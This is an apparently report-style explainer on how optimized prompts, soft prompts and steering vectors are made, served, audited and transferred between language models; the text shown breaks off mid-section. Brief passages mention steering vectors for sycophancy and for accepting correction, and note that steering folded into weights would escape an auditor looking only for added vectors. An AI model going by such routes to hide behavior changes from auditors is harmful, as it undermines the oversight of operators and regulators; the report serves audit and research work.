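# Optimized Prompts and Steering Vectors in Deployment: Access Requirements and Auditability

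## Optimized prompts, soft prompts and steering vectors, and who works with them

A large language model generates text using learned numbers called weights. An organization can change the model's behavior by retraining the weights, or by leaving them unchanged and adding something small when the model runs. Any such addition can be called an artifact. A text prompt is a familiar example, consisting of instructions or examples placed before the user's message. An optimized prompt is a text prompt whose wording was found by a program that automatically searches for text that scores well on a chosen measure. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that takes the place of a text prompt and does not correspond to any words. A steering vector is a fixed direction that the serving software adds to the model's internal state while the model generates text.

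Making, running and examining an optimized prompt, soft prompt or steering vector each require some kind of access to the model, and the people who need to do these things often work for different organizations. Which of the three is easiest to oversee therefore depends on who is overseeing it and what they want to find out.

One example can illustrate all of them. A company answers customer emails with a language model and wants the replies in its house style. It has 200 replies written by its best staff, each paired with the customer message it answers. Everyone at the company recognizes the style, but nobody can describe it much beyond "warm but brief". *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "output characteristics" for properties like this one, which concern how a model writes rather than what it writes about.

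### One request through the model

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived open with the lamp missing. Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. In a model of width d = 4,096, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers.

The row of embeddings then goes through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe the flow in a way that makes the later steps easy to follow. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Every token position thus carries a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and ends at the last layer. The numbers in it at a given layer and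 position are activations. At the top, the model converts the final vector into one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The software samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

A text prompt adds tokens before the customer's. A soft prompt adds vectors directly to the sequence of embeddings, without using tokens from the vocabulary. A steering vector is added to the residual stream at a chosen layer. None of the three changes the model's weights.

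*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's behavior to a landscape in which retraining reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. It groups soft prompts with the lighter forms of retraining because making one takes gradient-based training. Others classify them as prompts, but the classification matters less than where soft prompts enter the model.

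### What each method produces

Write $f(x; \theta, p)$ for the model's output on message $x$ with weights $\theta$ and prompt $p$. With sample messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$, desired replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a loss $L$ that grows as the output departs from the desired reply, prompt optimization looks for

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i; \theta, p),\, y_i\big)$$

where $p$ ranges over sequences of ordinary tokens and $\theta$ stays frozen. (Such a prompt is a hard prompt, since one can write it out as text.) Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, state the same problem as maximizing a performance score, and they bring soft prompts under the formula simply by changing the space of candidates.

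The formula does not specify how to search. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimizer that starts from a seed prompt and tries it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, and proposes a revision. If the revision does better on the batch, the optimizer adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set. Later revisions can start from any prompt in the pool that has the best score on at least one task, so the search does not keep refining one early prompt. In one example, the seed was a single line asking for a search query, and the final prompt was about a page of advice on what earlier searches tend to miss. On that task, multi-document question answering, the score of the open model Qwen3 8B rose from 42.33 to 62.33.

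A different kind of search works on the tokens directly. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) keep a set of adjustable vectors. In each round, they find the real token embedding nearest to each vector, compute the gradient of the loss at those embeddings, and use it to update the adjustable vectors. After many rounds, they take the tokens nearest to the final vectors as the prompt. They also address a problem similar to the house-style one, but with images. From several images in a shared style, they extracted a text prompt that applied the style to other scenes, without anyone having to describe it.

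Either search would give the company a text prompt, which might instruct the model to name the customer's problem in the first sentence and apologize once. Scoring the prompts is awkward because a company that cannot describe its style cannot write a rubric for it. The score has to come from the 200 replies themselves, for example from the probability the model assigns to them under a given prompt, or from a second model's judgment of how closely new replies resemble them.

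A soft prompt replaces the choice of tokens with a matrix $P$ of $k$ trained vectors, each of width $d$. If $E(x)$ is the embedded message, training looks for

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f([P; E(x_i)]; \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

where the brackets mean that the vectors of $P$ go in front of the message. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, explain the difference from a text prompt neatly. The author of a text prompt can only pick from the embeddings that the model already has, whereas training can set the vectors of a soft prompt to any values at all. It does so by backpropagation, which passes the error back through the frozen model and adjusts $P$ alone. In their experiments with Google's T5 models, prompts longer than 20 vectors brought only marginal gains. The company would train on its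 200 pairs of messages and replies and get a file of numbers, with no sentence anywhere in it about warmth or brevity.

A steering vector usually comes from an average, with no training at all. One collects contrast pairs, an example $x_i^+$ with the behavior and a matching example $x_i^-$ without it, runs both through the model, and records the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. Then

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\big), \qquad h' = h + c\,v$$

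During generation the software replaces the activation $h$ with $h'$, and the coefficient $c$ sets the strength. A negative $c$ pushes the other way. (Some researchers find the vector by optimization instead, but they apply it in the same manner.)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. The two texts in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end, so subtraction cancels nearly everything except the behavior. The researchers tried every layer, found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model, and added the vector at every position after the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a vector for accepting correction raised the average probability of the matching answers from 0.57 to 0.83 at $c = 1$ and lowered it to 0.45 at $c = -1$. The vector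 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a much smaller effect on the same kind of test, and at $c = 1$ it lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60 when it should have raised it. Larger multipliers made free-form text worse.

The 4,096 numbers are only part of the artifact, because the same vector applied at another layer or strength is a different intervention. Partly for this reason, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes direction, layer, position and strength before testing. Even when all four are fixed, the effect on the output depends on the hidden state that the vector is added to, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out.

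The company's 200 replies supply only the "with" half of each pair. It could generate the other half by having the unmodified model answer the same messages. But the staff's replies would differ from the model's in length and content as well as style, so the average may include some of those differences along with the warmth.

At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes. For a model of width 4,096 the company would store:

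| Artifact | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 3,000 characters | about 3 KB |
| Soft prompt | 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers | 163,840 bytes |
| Steering vector | 4,096 numbers for one layer | 8,192 bytes, plus layer, positions and strength |

All of these are tiny compared with the model. The largest T5 model that Lester and colleagues used has 11 billion parameters, which take up 22 gigabytes at the same precision. File size is a poor guide to how many token positions each artifact uses in a request. At roughly four characters per token, the 3,000-character prompt takes up about 750 positions in every request, while the soft prompt takes up 20 and the steering vector takes up none.

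### Access and the parties who have it

Black-box access allows a user only to send text to a model and receive text back, sometimes with token probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on third-party assessment of AI companies, calls it typical of current outside evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access because it yields evidence about the particular system under audit.

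White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues include gradients and fine-tuning in white-box access, and place token probabilities in a grey region between black-box and white-box access.

Activation write access is narrower. It is the ability to make the serving software add chosen vectors inside the running model, with or without holding the weights. A provider could offer it through an interface that accepts a vector, a layer number and a strength, while keeping the weights on its own servers. The nearest category in Casper and colleagues is "de facto white-box" access, which is much broader because it lets users run arbitrary processes on a model indirectly, though not copy its parameters.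 Applying a steering vector requires activation write access, whereas a text prompt works through any ordinary text interface.

Being shown a file is separate from having access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to a model, information about it and time to study it as separate things to negotiate. A company may give an auditor a copy of its prompt but only let them query the model, or give them the weights without ever telling them that a prompt exists.

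Three parties appear throughout this report. The developer trains the model and holds its weights. The operator builds a product on it, through an API or on its own servers; the company with the house style is an operator. The outside auditor is independent of both and checks claims about the deployed system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes similar parties in a hypothetical incident, in which a financial firm's assistant begins to push clients toward a fraudulent product. The model provider can look for a cause in the weights and training data. The firm has its prompts, logs and records of the assistant's actions, but cannot see inside the model. A regulator who arrives afterwards has only inputs and outputs to reason from.

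The scheme ties access to what an investigator can reach in a given case, not to job title. This is sensible because operators' access varies widely. If the company with the 200 replies rents a model through a text API, it controls little besides its prompt. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines can build and apply a steering vector the same day, without the developer knowing.

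### Four things "auditable" can mean

Ostermann and colleagues warn that an operator can apply steering dynamically, without changing the weights, and that this complicates attribution and accountability. The warning could refer to at least two problems. There may be no record of which vector was active when the model replied to a customer, or the record may be complete but leave open whether the vector affected the reply. Better logging solves only the first problem.

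Reading an artifact means predicting its effect on behavior from the artifact alone. A manager reads the house-style prompt as a page of text, while a specialist examines a vector's 4,096 numbers using whatever tools can relate them to words or behaviors.

Attribution means producing evidence that a particular artifact, or part of it, caused a particular behavior. Suppose the reply about the lamp promises a refund that company policy does not allow. A line about generosity in the prompt might seem to be the cause, but the model might have made the same promise without it. Someone has to test that, for instance by running the request again without the line.

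Recording means keeping a faithful copy of what was in use, with enough detail to run it again. That detail always includes the exact model version, and for a steering vector it also includes the layer, positions and strength. A company can do this even if nobody on its staff can interpret the file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise treat collecting and preserving evidence as separate phases from analyzing it.

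Verification means establishing that the artifact on record is the one that runs. The company may hand over a clear prompt and a tidy log while its servers use something else, by mistake or deliberately, and no one could tell from either document. The underlying model can also change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that when a provider silently updates a model, an outside investigator may no longer be able to reproduce earlier transcripts. They list the lack of a reliable way to attest which model version was running among the field's open problems.

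## What access is needed to make and to run each artifact

The organization that makes an artifact may need quite different access from the one that runs it. For example, a research group can use a downloaded model's gradients to find a text prompt, and anyone with a chat window can then paste that prompt in. So for each artifact, the company with the 200 staff replies has to ask whether it could make one and whether the server that runs its model would accept it.

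### A prompt search that needs only scored replies

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to work without any access to the inside of the model. It sends text, collects replies, and works from the replies and their scores. For the house style, one run would go like this:

1. The company splits its 200 pairs into 100 for feedback and 100 for selection. It scores a plain seed prompt, such as "Answer the customer's email", on every selection message.
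2. The optimizer draws a parent at random from the prompts that lead on at least one selection message, leaving out any that another prompt matches or beats across the board. A prompt that leads on twelve messages is twice as likely to come up as one that leads on six.
3. It runs the parent on a few feedback messages, say five, and a language model revises the prompt in light of the transcripts, scores and any written comments.
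4. The optimizer runs the revision on the same five messages and accepts it only if the average score rises. It then scores the accepted prompt on all 100 selection messages.
5. When the budget of calls runs out, the optimizer returns the prompt with the best average on the selection messages.

The written comments in step 3 help when nobody can describe the desired style. GEPA's scoring function can return text along with a numeric score, such as a compiler's error message or a human grader's reasons. A manager who cannot define "warm but brief" can still write "we'd never apologize twice" next to a reply.

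Suppose the search runs for 30 rounds and accepts ten new prompts. It generates 1,400 replies: 100 to score the seed, 300 in the small batches and 1,000 to score the accepted prompts. It also makes 30 calls for the rewriting, but most of the computation goes into deciding which prompts to keep. Selection also took up most of the runs in the published experiments, which used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task with Qwen3 8B. GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, although GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the model, had 24,000 runs per task. The random draw in step 2 seems to matter a good deal. On four of the tasks, drawing from the pool gained an average of 12.44 points over the seed, compared with 6.05 for always revising the current best prompt.

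GEPA also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, raising the average over six tasks from 53.03 to 65.22. Prompts it had found on Qwen3 8B helped there too. Most of those tasks have answers that a program can check. If the company instead uses a second model to judge style, the search will favor whatever that model happens to score highly.

### Token search with gradients

GEPA gets its ideas for new wording from a language model that reads transcripts. A gradient-guided search gets them from calculus. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the token now at some position in the prompt, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at that embedding. Swapping in another token $v$ changes the loss by roughly

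$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_t) \cdot g$$

One backward pass through the model gives $g$, which can rank every token in the vocabulary as a replacement without trying any of them. The estimate is crude when the new embedding is far from the old one, so the search still has to run the model on the promising candidates. Wen and colleagues use the same kind of gradient to update their adjustable vectors.

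Computing the gradient $g$ requires the model's weights, but running the finished prompt does not, because it consists of ordinary tokens. *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (Diao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) classes both AutoPrompt, an early automatic search over tokens, and ordinary soft-prompt training as needing the model's parameters and gradients, but only AutoPrompt produces tokens that a text API can accept. A company that rents a closed model could run a gradient-guided search on an open model and send the resulting prompt to the closed one. The closed model would accept the prompt but might respond to it differently than the open model does.

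Diao and colleagues' own method searches over tokens without using the model's gradients. For each position $i$ in the prompt it keeps a list of probabilities $p_i$, one for each candidate entry. It draws $I$ complete prompts from these probabilities, sends each one with the same training examples, and computes a loss $L_k$ from the predictions that come back. It then estimates a gradient for the probabilities:

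$$g_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L_k - \bar{L}\big)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P\big(t_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $t_i^{(k)}$ is the entry drawn for position $i$ in prompt $k$, and $\bar{L}$ is the average loss. The method moves $p_i$ a small step against $g_i$, so entries that appear in prompts with below-average loss become more likely. The estimate is noisy with only black-box access. The researchers kept the candidate list between 50 and 200 entries because a long list made the search unstable.

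### Why making a vector takes access to the model's internals

A soft prompt of 20 vectors in a model of width 4,096 has 81,920 adjustable numbers. One could estimate the effect of each by nudging it slightly and running the model again, but a single training step would then take more than 80,000 runs. Backpropagation gets all 81,920 effects from one forward and one backward pass. If $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the activations after each of the model's $m$ layers, the chain rule gives

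$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_m}\,\frac{\partial h_m}{\partial h_{m-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\,\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial P}$$

The middle factors depend on the layers' weights and activations, so anyone doing this calculation needs the model itself.

Black-box tuning, which Diao and colleagues list, is an exception because it finds a soft prompt without the model's gradients. But it still produces vectors, and the GPT-3 API accepted only tokens, so they could not compare it with their own method on GPT-3.

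Making a steering vector by averaging requires no gradients. With 200 contrast pairs, 400 forward passes are enough. But the company needs the activations from those passes, and it has no practical way to recover them from the text an API returns.

| Artifact | Access needed to make it | Access needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompt, from scored replies | Black-box access and a way to score replies | Any text interface |
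| Optimized prompt, from gradient-guided search | White-box access to some model, possibly a different one | Any text interface |
| Soft prompt, ordinary training | Gradients from the model that will run it | An interface that accepts embeddings |
| Soft prompt, gradient-free search | An interface that accepts embeddings, and a way to score replies | An interface that accepts embeddings |
| Steering vector, from contrast pairs | Activations from the model that will run it | Activation write access |

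### Hosts that keep the weights and accept vectors

Someone has to hold the model's weights to run a soft prompt or a steering vector, but that can be the host rather than the user. Goedecke argues in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, a blog post from May 2026, that people who use a model through an API can't steer it because they have neither its weights nor its activations. That seems right about the big commercial APIs, but it describes what those companies offer rather than what a host can do.

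Goodfire, an interpretability company, sold access of this kind. It used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into many directions called features. A customer picked features and set their strengths. In Goodfire's documentation, the customer sends these edits in an extra field of an ordinary chat request in OpenAI's format. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) gave a brand voice for a customer service agent as an example of what customers could build, which is almost exactly the house-style problem. According to a February 2026 notice at the top of the same page, the company has deprecated the demonstration interface and the API.

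A smaller service is still running on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, as it stood in mid-November 2026, users can upload their own vectors. Each upload specifies a model, a layer, a point within the layer and a default strength. The service then returns the steered reply next to an unsteered one. It accepts 240 steering requests an hour, and only for models that it has enabled.

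IBM offered something similar for soft prompts under the name "prompt tuning". Customers of its watsonx.ai platform supplied examples, and the platform trained and served the soft prompt. IBM deprecated the feature in the cloud version on 19 June 2025, according to its *What's new for watsonx as a Service*, and removed it that December from the edition that customers install on their own systems. Tripathy (2025), in *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available*, warned that upgrading would also remove any soft prompts already deployed. It is less clear whether IBM has removed the feature from the cloud version. In January 2026 IBM's *Prompt tuning* page still listed the removal as "in the future", and in July its *Model tuning* page described the method as if it were available.

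An operator that runs its own server can also let other people send it their vectors. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, from the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, describes a flag that whoever starts the server can set to let clients send embeddings in place of text or mixed in with it. The embeddings need not match any token in the vocabulary, so clients can send a trained soft prompt. For the company's 20 vectors, this would add about 218 kilobytes to each request. But embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the server, and the documentation advises enabling the flag only for trusted users, which gives a public host a reason to leave it off. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature in NVIDIA's NIM serving software and suggests, among other uses, keeping sensitive text away from the server. NVIDIA also warns that the embeddings must come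 from exactly the model that the server runs.

Steering vectors need a plug-in to run on vLLM because, as Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v1*, vLLM alone gives no way to read or change a model's internal states. They say serving software generally leaves out such features to save cost. Their plug-in, from IBM, restores this access. A configuration file specifies the vector, the layers and the strength, and a single request can override all of these. By default, the plug-in builds the steering step into the sequence of GPU operations that the server records once and replays, and Ko and colleagues say this slows generation only a little. Since the plug-in works with vLLM's network server as well as on a single machine, a client without access to a model's weights could still send it a vector.

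*EasySteer* (2025) similarly puts a wrapper around each layer as the model loads. Another plug-in, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, shows why steering is harder on a busy server than in a notebook. vLLM processes tokens from many requests in one pass through the model, so the plug-in has to track which positions belong to which request. Otherwise, one customer's vector would be applied to another customer's reply.

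To run a soft prompt or a steering vector, a user needs an interface that accepts vectors, or one that accepts a reference to vectors stored by the host. To make a vector, a Neuronpedia user can download an open model, compute the vector on that copy and upload it. If a closed model had an interface that accepted vectors but never returned activations, its users could not compute a vector by averaging activations. They would have to choose one from a catalog, as Goodfire's customers did, or search for one using only scored replies.

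A host that accepts customized weights offers another way in. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$, and that someone adds to $W$ the product of a direction $v$ and a row of numbers $s^\top$. Then

$$(W + v s^\top)\,a = W a + (s^\top a)\,v$$

The edited layer pushes the activations along $v$, with a strength that depends on $a$. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) similarly showed that an edit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with an input-dependent strength. An auditor who looks only for added vectors would miss this steering because it is now part of the weights. A check would have to compare those weights with the original ones.

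### Three operators with the same 200 replies

A company that rents a closed model through a text API can run GEPA as described above, using a second model to judge style, and put the winning prompt before every customer message. It could also compute a steering vector on an open model, but its provider's API offers no way to apply one. The prompt is the only one of the three artifacts it can use.

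A company that hosts an open-weight model can make and run all three. For a soft prompt, it would load the model in training software, run backpropagation on the 200 pairs and serve the resulting file through vLLM's embedding option. For a steering vector, it would compute the average outside vLLM and then write the configuration file for the plug-in. Ko and colleagues also compute the average before deployment.

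Computing the average takes minutes, but choosing the layer and the strength can take much longer. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) summarizes a project at Ramp, a financial software company. Ramp's engineers found Qwen 2.5 7B too unstable under steering, switched to Gemma 3 27B, and tried 1,280 configurations before settling on layers and strengths. They were building a playground for steering toward many concepts, so a company with one house style might need fewer trials. Each trial still needs a score, and scoring style is no easier for the company here than it was for prompts.

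Goedecke's post discusses a simpler tool, DwarfStar 4, by the developer known as antirez. It runs the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a local machine and has steering built in. In May 2026 its only example was a vector for verbosity, which Goedecke calls a toy because a user can just ask the model to be brief. He thinks prompting beats most basic uses of steering for the same reason. Steering might be better suited to a style that nobody can put into words, but the company would have to run an experiment on its own replies to find out.

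The third company uses a host that offers steering. In 2025 that could have been Goodfire. The company would have looked for features that made replies warmer and shorter, adjusted their strengths, and sent the edits with each request, without having a copy of the model's weights. In February 2026 it would have had to look for another way to produce its house style. Neuronpedia would accept a vector made from the 200 replies if the company had computed it on a model that Neuronpedia runs, but four requests a minute is enough only for testing an idea, not for running a busy support desk. Otherwise the company could move to its own servers or go back to a prompt. An operator that depends on a hosted vector interface takes a risk that the first company avoids, because almost any host will accept a text prompt.

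### Closed models and steering in production

As of mid-November 2026, there was no public sign that any major closed-model API let customers add steering vectors. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a provider could offer the feature privately to a few customers or mention it only in documentation that few people read. Goedecke's remark that only OpenAI could identify or expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5 dates from May and may be outdated, since providers change their interfaces often.

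A developer might instead run a steering vector on its own model all the time, as part of the product, without offering the controls to anyone. Goedecke thinks that the large laboratories do not do this. He says that they train a model when they want it to behave differently, and that their work on steering serves interpretability and safety research. He qualifies this with "as far as I know", and he does not write as an insider. His reasoning is plausible, since a company that can retrain its model has less need of a vector, but a developer might still want a quick fix between training runs. Ko and colleagues give such on-the-fly patches as a reason for building their plug-in.

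The published cases of steering are mostly demonstrations. In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its closed model that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified one internal feature. The demonstration showed that a developer can serve a steered closed model to the public, but Anthropic did not intend it as a lasting product. In January 2026 Anthropic published experiments on open-weight models with activation capping, which stops activations from going past a set limit along a chosen direction. Neuronpedia now offers the method as "Projection Cap", for keeping a model in its assistant persona. Neither case is evidence that Anthropic steers the models it sells.

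IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* comes closest to identifying a commercial user of steering. It reports that several businesses, including the startup KRNEL, use the IBM plug-in, but does not specify whether they use it to change activations or only to read them, for example to detect attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions.

This evidence does not rule out steering in production. Settling the question would require at least a systematic check of developers' system cards, engineering posts and API terms, which would find only what they chose to disclose. Providers do not always announce changes to a model's behavior. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion piece hostile to the company, says that Anthropic covertly throttled AI researchers' work on its Fable 5 model and made the throttling visible only after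 the researchers noticed. The piece gives no mechanism, so it is not evidence of steering. If the account is accurate, however, customers noticed the effects of a deliberate change before the company disclosed it.

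## Whether an artifact made for one model works on another

The company with the house style will probably have to change models eventually. Its provider might retire the model it rents or update it under the same name, or a cheaper model might become available. The company would want to keep using the prompt, soft prompt or steering vector it already paid to make.

Someone who tells the company that its prompt "works" on the new model could mean several things. The new model might merely accept the prompt and run. It might do better with the prompt than without it. Or the prompt might change the new model's behavior in the same way that it changed the old one's. Improvement is the easiest of these to put a number on. Write $S_B(p)$ for the average score of model $B$ with prompt $p$, and $p_0$ for the plain prompt that the search started from. The gain on $B$ is

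$$G_B(p) = S_B(p) - S_B(p_0)$$

and the prompt improves $B$ if this is positive. Even equal gains on two models would not show that the prompt does the same thing on both. It could raise both style scores by ten points while leading only one of the models to promise refunds.

Any model that accepts text can run a text prompt that fits within its input limit. The company has to run tests to learn whether the prompt improves the new model's output, or whether it has the same effect as it did on the original model.

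### Optimized prompts on a second model

Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompts that GEPA had found on Qwen3 8B unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over six tasks rose from 53.03 to 62.03, a gain of 9.00 points. MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimizer, gained only 5.64 points even though it optimized its prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GEPA gained 12.19 points when it did the same, so the gain from the Qwen prompts was about a quarter smaller.

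The gains vary a good deal from task to task, which the averages don't show. The table gives the gain in points on each task, assuming that the transferred prompts are the ones that produced GEPA's main scores on Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Qwen prompts on Qwen3 8B | Qwen prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 20.00 | 27.67 | 31.00 |
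| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 17.00 | 8.34 | 5.34 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 11.03 | 11.48 | 15.90 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 4.67 | 3.34 | 10.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 3.25 | 1.11 | 5.93 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 1.71 | 2.04 | 4.93 |
| Average | 9.62 | 9.00 | 12.19 |

About half of the transferred gain comes from HotpotQA, and without it the average gain would be 5.3 points. The search advice in the HotpotQA prompt is about the task rather than any particular model, which may be why it transferred so well. On HoVer, the Qwen prompts improved GPT-4.1 Mini's score half as much as they had improved Qwen's, but they still beat the prompts that GEPA made on GPT-4.1 Mini. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since AIME-2025 has only 30 problems.

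Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, found weaker transfer with GRACE, an optimizer that revises a prompt until it stops improving and then compresses it. They optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five hard reasoning tasks, which raised that model's average score from 77.45 to 94.13. The same prompts raised Llama-3.3-70B from 77.93 to 85.17 and GPT-4.1 from 74.31 to 80.21. Prompts optimized directly on GPT-4.1 raised its average to 93.79, so the DeepSeek-V3 prompts produced only about 30% of that gain.

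The shortfall was very uneven. On Geometric Shapes, which asks a model to name a shape from its drawing commands, the DeepSeek prompt took GPT-4.1 from 43.00 to 52.00, while a prompt made on GPT-4.1 took it to 94.50. On Movie Recommendation, starting from 75.00, the two prompts reached 92.14 and 97.14. On Epistemic, a test of reasoning about beliefs, the DeepSeek prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score from 87.00 to 82.50. It had raised the scores of both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama on that task, so success on two models did not guarantee success on another. (Shi and colleagues report the best test result among the prompts that did well in validation, which probably flatters the directly optimized scores a little.)

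### The chess experiment

Results from two or three models may not generalize. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six optimizers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the search and 559 others for testing. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move of the reference solution. Every search started from a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move.

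For seven of the eight models, the researchers took the prompt that had scored highest on the test puzzles in any single run and gave it unchanged to each of the others. The eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, only received prompts, because its best prompt was still the one it had started with. Across the 49 pairs of source and target models, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 (about a third) and stayed the same in two.

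The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13 raised the share of puzzles solved by all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. Jev is an unusual source because it writes no text and only chooses from a list of legal moves, and it solved just 7.27% of the puzzles with the starting prompt. Its optimized prompt still raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.49% to 17.59%, which is higher than the 16.28% average for the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself.

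Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from a prompt optimized for it, 7.57 points on average with an optimizer called SIMBA, but the same prompt lowered the scores of five of the other seven models. Flash Lite's SIMBA prompts were short and consisted mostly of worked examples. Perhaps examples that fit the way one model responds cause errors in another, but Lesort and colleagues did not test this.

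A change of 0.18 percentage points is one puzzle in 559, so the split between gains and losses is only a rough guide. The researchers also chose the prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, which probably makes each model's gains with its own prompt look larger than they would on new puzzles. Still, four of the eight models improved significantly, in the statistical sense, with prompts from other models.

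Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models helped larger ones, while prompts from large models did worse on smaller ones. GEPA's result and the move from Jev to DeepSeek fit this pattern. But the pattern appeared in only a few cases in the chess experiment as a whole, and it seems too unreliable to replace testing a prompt on the new model.

An optimized prompt that helps a model on one task may not help the same model on another. Lesort and colleagues had three of the models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten starting positions. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. With the optimized prompt, the average gap for Flash Lite fell from 56.01 to 52.65, but none of the three models improved significantly. Likewise, a house-style prompt the company tested on parcel complaints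 may do little for billing questions.

### Soft prompts and embedding width

A soft prompt may not even load on a second model, because its vectors must match the model's width. For example, vectors of 4,096 numbers cannot go into a model of width 5,120.

A soft prompt trained for one model can be used as input to another model of the same width, but each model learns its own embedding table. A vector close to the embedding of "warm" in one table may not be close to any related embedding in the other.

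Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, tried this with seven small models of width 768. The task was to complete factual statements, such as one about where Dante was born. Soft prompts that they trained on BERT scored 48.25% on BERT, 4.17% on T5 and 0.01% on GPT-2. Every pair of unrelated models scored below 5%, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 26.91%. (Hard prompts from a gradient-guided search also lost accuracy on other models, but usually less.)

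The exceptions were distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones. Soft prompts from RoBERTa scored 39.86% on DistilRoBERTa, whose own soft prompts scored 45.26%. Prompts from BERT scored only 11.89% on DistilBERT. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that these transfers worked because a distilled model's embeddings start out as copies of the larger model's. An updated model that starts from its predecessor's weights might behave similarly. If so, an old soft prompt would load without an error and partly work, and the operator might not notice the problem.

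Turning a soft prompt's vectors into words that can be sent to another model can destroy the prompt's effect. Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each vector of the BERT soft prompts with the nearest token in the vocabulary, and accuracy on BERT itself fell from 48.26% to 1.21%. The nearest tokens were the same for several different kinds of fact, so the replacement lost whatever distinguished the prompts. When training started from real words, the nearest tokens at the end were still those words. Wen and colleagues' search avoids this problem because it computes the loss at real tokens.

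These models are old and very small, but newer models can also differ in width, and each still has its own private coordinates. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Su and colleagues that learns a projection from one model's embedding space to the other's. If the house-style company hosts the new model, it can more easily train a new soft prompt on the 200 pairs of messages and replies it already has.

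### Why a direction means nothing in another model

Steering vectors have the same problem with width, and a more fundamental one that remains when the widths match. Nothing in training requires a particular one of the 4,096 numbers at a layer to represent a particular thing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) makes this point precise.

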